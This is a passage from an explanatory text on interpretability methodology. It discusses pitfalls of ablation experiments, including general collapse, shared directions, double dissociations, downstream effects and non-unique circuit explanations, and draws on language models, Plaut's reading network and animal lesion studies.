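General collapse is not always obvious. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in OLMo-7B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. A model may still be able to choose the best of four fixed answers after damage that makes free writing impossible. That explanation is simpler than a loss of fluency that spared knowledge, which an experimenter could easily infer from these results.

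Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found small sets of critical neurons in 21 language models. They asked one model with 70 billion parameters for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 74 per cent with one critical neuron silenced, 46 per cent with two, and 0.0005 per cent with three. Silencing such sets also ruined the models' predictions of ordinary text, so the failure on this question does not show that the three neurons store the fact.

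Testing on unrelated material is an easy way to avoid this error. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that silencing the same five neurons made LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes pictures, collapse on all ten categories of object tested. If only one category had been tested, the five neurons could have been mistaken for neurons specific to that kind of object.

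These results don't extend to every model or every large weight. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models by removing weights at published coordinates. In five others, they chose weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. The weights whose removal does the most damage are also evidently not the best ones to train for a task. When they trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised it from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent.

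A replacement trained to restore behaviour can do so in a different way from the part it replaces. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to repair the damage. The patch recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance without relearning the original weight. In a rescue experiment on a suspected forward model, the experimenter should therefore build the replacement predictor beforehand and not tune it to the agent's performance.

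### One direction with several functions

Even when an experimenter has found the activity that carries an agent's predictions, deleting it may damage something else. Suppose two units have to carry three quantities: the size of the predicted turn $p$, the battery level $b$ and the distance to the lamp $\ell$. None of them is ever negative. The network gives each quantity a direction of length 1 in the plane of the two units' activity, at 120 degrees to the others:

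$$h = p\,e_1 + b\,e_2 + \ell\,e_3, \qquad e_i \cdot e_j = -\tfrac{1}{2} \text{ for } i \neq j$$

Later parts of the network read each quantity as the activity along its direction and treat negative readings as zero. This is exact when only one quantity is active. A battery level of 10 gives a reading of 10 along its own direction and −5 along each of the other two.

If the experimenter deletes direction $e_1$ to remove the prediction, the battery reading drops from 10 to 7.5, even though the agent was not predicting a turn. If the battery level and the distance are both 10, each reads 5 before the deletion and 0 after it. An agent that needed either quantity to steer would then steer badly for a reason unrelated to prediction. Deleting a different single direction doesn't help, because it would leave part of the prediction behind.

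Real networks share neurons between functions. Liu and colleagues (2025), cited by Subramanian and colleagues, studied groups of neurons that help language models recall particular kinds of fact. Some neurons helped with several kinds, and silencing the neurons for one kind could affect recall of another. Li and Subramani found heavily overlapping components for different language tasks, which may reflect the same sort of sharing.

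A path cut can sometimes solve the problem. The experimenter can block the prediction only where it enters the optomotor reflex, instead of deleting $e_1$ from the shared activity, which leaves the battery and distance readings intact. But this requires a connection that carries only the prediction. If the same connection also carries the battery level to the reflex, the experimenter should measure how much of the failure remains with the agent's battery level held constant.

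### Two lesions with opposite effects

Neuropsychologists often look for a stronger pattern called a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but spares task B, and another does the reverse. Neither general collapse nor one task being harder can explain this pattern. Neuropsychologists have traditionally concluded from it that the two tasks depend on separate modules.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes a double dissociation in reading. One patient could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while another could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. In 1995, David Plaut produced the same pattern by damaging a network that had no module for either kind of word.

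Plaut's network learned to convert the spelling of 40 words into meaning, and meaning into sound. Its "clean-up" units helped it settle on the correct meaning. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. The network represented concrete words with more features of meaning, so it relied more on clean-up to read them. Abstract words had fewer features, and the network relied more on the direct connections for those. It used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but to different degrees.

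Bullinaria is sceptical of stronger claims about double dissociations in networks without modules. In his simulations with Nick Chater, the apparent double dissociations seen in small networks became single dissociations in larger ones. A single unit in a small network can have such a large effect that it is almost a module by itself. Avoiding this can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Bullinaria still accepts Plaut's result, and sees the disagreement as being about whether to call the two damaged sites modules.

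The lesions revealed a real division of labour in Plaut's network between direct connections and clean-up. Someone who knew only the scores would have thought the division was between abstract and concrete words.

Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were the two ends of a bell curve of performance. Experimenters who make many random lesions should report the whole distribution, because the two most extreme cases can easily look like evidence for modules.

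A double dissociation is also possible in the agent with the optomotor reflex. Suppose the experimenter tests a commanded turn of 10 and, separately, an outside push of 5 while the agent commands no turn. The agent has either a forward model or a switch that turns the reflex off during commanded turns. Both agents give the same results:

| Lesion | Turning rate when commanded to turn at 10 | Turning rate when pushed at 5 |
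|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Coupling cut | 2 | 1 |
| Reflex removed | 10 | 5 |

Cutting the coupling impairs only the commanded turn, and removing the reflex impairs only the response to the push. This perfect double dissociation shows that the coupling and the reflex do different jobs, but it provides no evidence about whether the coupling carries a prediction.

The second lesion does expose a boosted command, because without the reflex to oppose it, the agent turns at 50.

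Chater agrees that double dissociations can't be used as a general rule for finding modules, but points out that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. For example, one patient could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading. By the same reasoning, a reaching error that matches where the hand was 138 milliseconds earlier is much better evidence for a forward model than clumsiness is.

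The types of error that a lesion causes can also be informative. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged a 13-billion-parameter model, varying the layer, the proportion of the layer they disturbed and the amount of noise. They gave it the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests as stroke patients and sorted its errors into types, such as errors of meaning (calling a sheep a "goat") and errors of sound (calling it a "sheeb").

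A statistical model trained on patients used each pattern of errors to estimate where a person's brain damage would be. The estimates resembled the actual lesions of patients with similar errors more closely than chance in 67 per cent of the naming conditions and 68 per cent of the sentence conditions. This is a weaker test of the language model than it appears, because the researchers chose comparison patients with similar errors, so a match depends heavily on how well the statistical model works for people. Fridriksson and colleagues don't infer that the language model and the brain share a mechanism. Their method of classifying errors is still useful because it can distinguish lesions that lower overall accuracy by the same amount.

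### When the fault lies downstream

Silencing one part of a brain can also stop another part from working properly. Otchy and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats and a small area called Nif in songbirds. The rats' learned movements and the birds' courtship songs became much worse, but both skills recover on their own after permanent lesions of the same areas.

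*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* traced the songbirds' sudden failure to a second area downstream. Silencing the first area had altered the second area's activity, and the birds recovered once the second area had readjusted. The abstract claims to resolve the discrepancy only for songbirds, so the rats may have recovered for a different reason, such as other areas compensating for the permanent damage.

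An area has a permissive role if it keeps another area working, and an instructive role if it supplies the content of a behaviour. A forward model would be instructive, because its output determines how much incoming sensation is cancelled.

The unit that is normally at 5 shows how a permissive role can produce a large failure. Zeroing it gave an average squared error of 26, but the error would drop to 1 if the next layer learned to subtract 0 instead of 5. The downstream area in the birds may have adjusted similarly.

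Researchers could turn this into a test for artificial agents. After removing a suspected forward model, they could retrain only the next layer's constant offsets. If normal behaviour returns across commands of different sizes and directions, the removed part probably supplied little more than a constant, because new offsets can't replace a prediction that has to change with each command. This is a separate experiment from the removal, so the researchers should also report the initial failure.

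Recovery after permanent damage doesn't prove that an area was only permissive. *Methods matter* describes the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can both trigger eye movements. Animals recover after permanently losing either one, but have lasting problems after losing both. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* adds that deficits are often worst soon after an area stops working and may continue to change for a long time. A single measurement can therefore make an area look more or less important than it is.

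Sommer and Wurtz's injections and the magnetic pulses used by Miall and colleagues were both sudden disruptions, so this problem could affect both studies. Sommer and Wurtz can answer it fairly well, because the downstream neurons they recorded still responded normally to light at their usual location.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even after an experimenter has ruled out general collapse, shared functions and downstream effects, more than one explanation of the network may fit all the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search thoroughly.

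Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They removed everything outside a chosen circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits that did. On average, they could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. One way to compute XOR, for example, is to work out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and then combine the answers. They matched the intermediate steps of a candidate algorithm to groups of neurons, changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms, but 159 different matches passed this test perfectly, with at least one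 for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further. This suggests that testing an agent on more behaviours could help eliminate false interpretations.

The problem is probably less severe for a forward model than these counts suggest. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to expose a wrong explanation. A robot has many more possible inputs because its states and commands vary. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem extends beyond logic gates.

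They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it allows people to predict and control the network. That is reasonable for many purposes, but we can decide whether an agent contains a forward model only if the explanations agree on that point, even if they differ on others. If an agent has two interchangeable forward models, an experimenter can keep either one and preserve the behaviour. The resulting circuits differ, but both contain a forward model. The problem is more serious when one explanation is a forward model and the other is a boosted command, because only the forward model predicts sensory input.

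The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much error the experimenter allows. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) examined a published circuit of 148 neurons in a simulation of fly walking. Removing any one of its three interneurons, the neurons between its inputs and its motor outputs, made the circuit fail. When they allowed an average loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it was the only sufficient circuit of its size that they found. At 0.10, they found alternatives.

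Mahdavi and colleagues also note that this circuit reportedly keeps the walking rhythm, but the rhythm's speed no longer varies normally with the strength of the stimulus. A test that checked only whether the rhythm was present would miss that failure, just as measuring only the turning agent's final angle would miss a boosted command.
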